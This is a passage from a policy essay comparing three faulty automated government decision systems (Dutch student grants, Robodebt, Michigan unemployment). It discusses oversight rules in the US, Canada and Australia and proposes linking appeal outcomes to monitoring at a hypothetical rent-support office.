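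Lawyers who represented claimants noticed the pattern, and in April 2015 a union, a legal charity and several claimants sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated findings later that year. Its own case files were the decisive records. Staff used them to review 22,427 findings that the system had made alone and found that about 93% were wrong. The agency also reversed many findings in which staff had taken some part.

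The state refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's highest court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year. By then, some people had waited almost nine years, and refunds could not reverse bankruptcies or evictions.

| | Student grants | Robodebt | Michigan |
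|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the fault | Journalists, using students' court cases | Benefit recipients, their lawyers and tribunal members | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Records that proved it | DUO's files joined to population statistics | Tribunal rulings, income records and officials' papers | The agency's case files |
| From start to stop | 11 years | More than 3 years | About 2 years |
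| Money for those affected | €47 million in refunds, about €40 million more in compensation | Most of A$2.4 billion | About $41 million, including legal fees |
| Machine learning | No | No | No, by most accounts |

All three systems were simple enough for a person to recalculate a result by hand, so technical complexity doesn't explain the delays. In each case an outsider had to put together many people's files, and the organisation had to accept what the files showed. With a machine-learning model, the calculation itself might be disputed too.

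### Individual rights or stronger institutions

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive rights to information that they lack the time or expertise to use. Those who share this concern want regulators with staff and powers, and collective claims that need only a few people to come forward. Individuals also see only their own case. A Dutch student could show an inspector that she lived at her address, but not that DUO had picked her because of a biased score.

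Robodebt supports this view. Hundreds of individual victories did not stop the scheme, and the class action secured money for people who had never complained. Some people harmed by AI in the European Union can also claim collectively, because approved consumer organisations can bring joint actions against businesses to enforce the AI Act. That procedure probably would not cover a city's rent-support office.

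Others object that institutions depend on individuals to bring problems to them. Courts generally require the person who sues to have standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute, and she needs evidence of what happened to her. Without individual rights, the 376 student cases that journalists counted and the 424 Australian rulings that a commission cited would not exist. Someone who cannot obtain her own record can't give it to a lawyer, a union or a regulator.

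Regulators, audits and settlements can also fall short. The Dutch data protection authority did not report on the student checks until 2024, after journalists had exposed them and the minister had stopped using the score. Audits do not reliably make up for such delays. Verma and colleagues note that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, and Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that audits seldom lead to anyone being held accountable. Collective settlements may also undervalue individual losses. An average payment of less than A$300 would have meant little to someone who had lost her home over a false debt, which is a reason to offer individual assessments as well as flat payments.

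The disagreement is partly about where to spend limited money. If a government can afford either 50 investigators or an easier form for access requests, the investigators would probably find more faults like the lost documents. But the investigators would find those faults faster if people could get their records and pass them on. The three cases suggest that individual rights are most useful when someone has a duty to look at what the cases have in common.

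A Dutch state commission on discrimination recommends that public services stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. This would prevent some faults that neither appeals nor regulators catch in time. It would not have prevented Robodebt, which used a bad method of calculating income and did not profile anyone.

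### Rules that join testing, monitoring and appeal

Some governments now require several of these practices together. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It calls AI "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must:

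- test the system before using it and assess its likely impact;
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
- train the staff who use it and provide human oversight;
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- consult users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The government's 2025 inventory, updated ten days after the deadline, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445 (about 1 in 8) as high-impact, according to Caputo. Agencies decide for themselves which uses are high-impact, much as New York employers decide whether their hiring tools are covered. The totals also don't show how many of the 445 have an appeal process that people use, or how many appeals succeed.

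The memorandum omits its 2024 predecessor's requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. It also binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover a state unemployment office like Michigan's.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, provides more clearly for the people affected. Federal departments must tell people beforehand that a decision will be automated, explain it afterwards and tell them how to challenge it. Departments must also test each system for unintended bias before launch and monitor its outcomes. They must fill in a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels, and publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive is an internal government policy and does not cover provinces, cities or private firms.

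If the Canadian rules applied to the rent-support office, the applicant would receive an explanation and a way to appeal, and staff would monitor the results. But her successful appeal might be filed separately from the monitoring report. Neither set of rules, as first issued, clearly requires an agency to look for other people affected by a fault that an appeal reveals. The EU's directive on platform work comes closer by requiring platforms to prevent similar decisions, but this protects future workers more than those already suspended.

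The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) drew on the 424 rulings to address this gap. It recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish such decisions. It also wanted managers to review and respond to feedback from frontline staff, and an outside body to have the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

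### Passing appeal results into monitoring

The rent-support office could adopt a small version of the commission's idea:

1. Reviewers record the cause of every successful appeal from a short list, such as "document missing" or "income wrong".
2. Five successful appeals with the same cause in one month set off an alarm.
3. The office stops deleting logs and calls the successful applicants to find out what went wrong.
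4. It searches for everyone with the same fault, reopens their cases and writes to them.
5. It tells the software company, which repairs the form and warns its other customers.
6. It publishes the number of people affected and the number it has paid.

With 20 successful appeals a month about missing documents, this alarm would go off in the first month of results. If those results arrived in February and the repair took until the end of March, the fault would harm 600 people instead of 2,400, and they would miss €360,000 in payments instead of €4.68 million. The applicant would still receive a refusal in March, but in April she would get a letter and her money, whether or not she had appealed.

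Recording a cause takes perhaps a minute, which adds up to about 104 hours a year at 520 appeals a month. Four false alarms a year, at 20 hours each to investigate, would add 80 hours, for a total of 184, a little more than a month's work for one caseworker. Reopening 600 cases at half an hour each would take another 300 hours, but waiting until the end of the year would mean reopening 2,400, which would take 1,200 hours. In a year without a fault, the office would spend the 184 hours and find nothing, so a manager under pressure might well cut the work.

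The alarm also depends on people appealing. If only 1 in 100 of the people wrongly refused appealed, there would be two successful appeals a month, too few to set off the alarm. To cover that case, staff could call 300 randomly chosen refused applicants every month. At ten minutes a call, this would take 50 hours a month, more than three times the staff time the alarm needs. An office without that much staff time might call 100 people and expect to find about four wrong refusals instead of 12.

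If a fifth similar appeal means an office has to reopen hundreds of cases, the office has an incentive to record that appeal under "other". Managers could check a sample of the codes, but they have the same incentive. It would be safer to send the monthly counts to an ombudsman or tribunal, which could ask, for example, why the office had upheld 20 appeals about missing documents and reopened no other cases.

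Keeping records longer reduces privacy, but the office could limit this by keeping only a name, contact details, the number of files received and saved, and the decision. These are enough to find people and include nothing about their income or debts. Contact details go out of date, as DUO found, so the office would also need a public notice and a way for people to come forward.

The letter should say what happened: "Our form lost one of your documents, and we refused you because of it." If it only apologised vaguely, the applicant would still receive her €3,000 or less, but she would not learn that she could also ask for the late fees. If the office paid everyone whose upload log showed a missing file, without asking for the document again, a few people who had sent the wrong document would receive money they did not qualify for. Asking again would exclude them, but also anyone who had since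 thrown the document away or moved and not received the letter.
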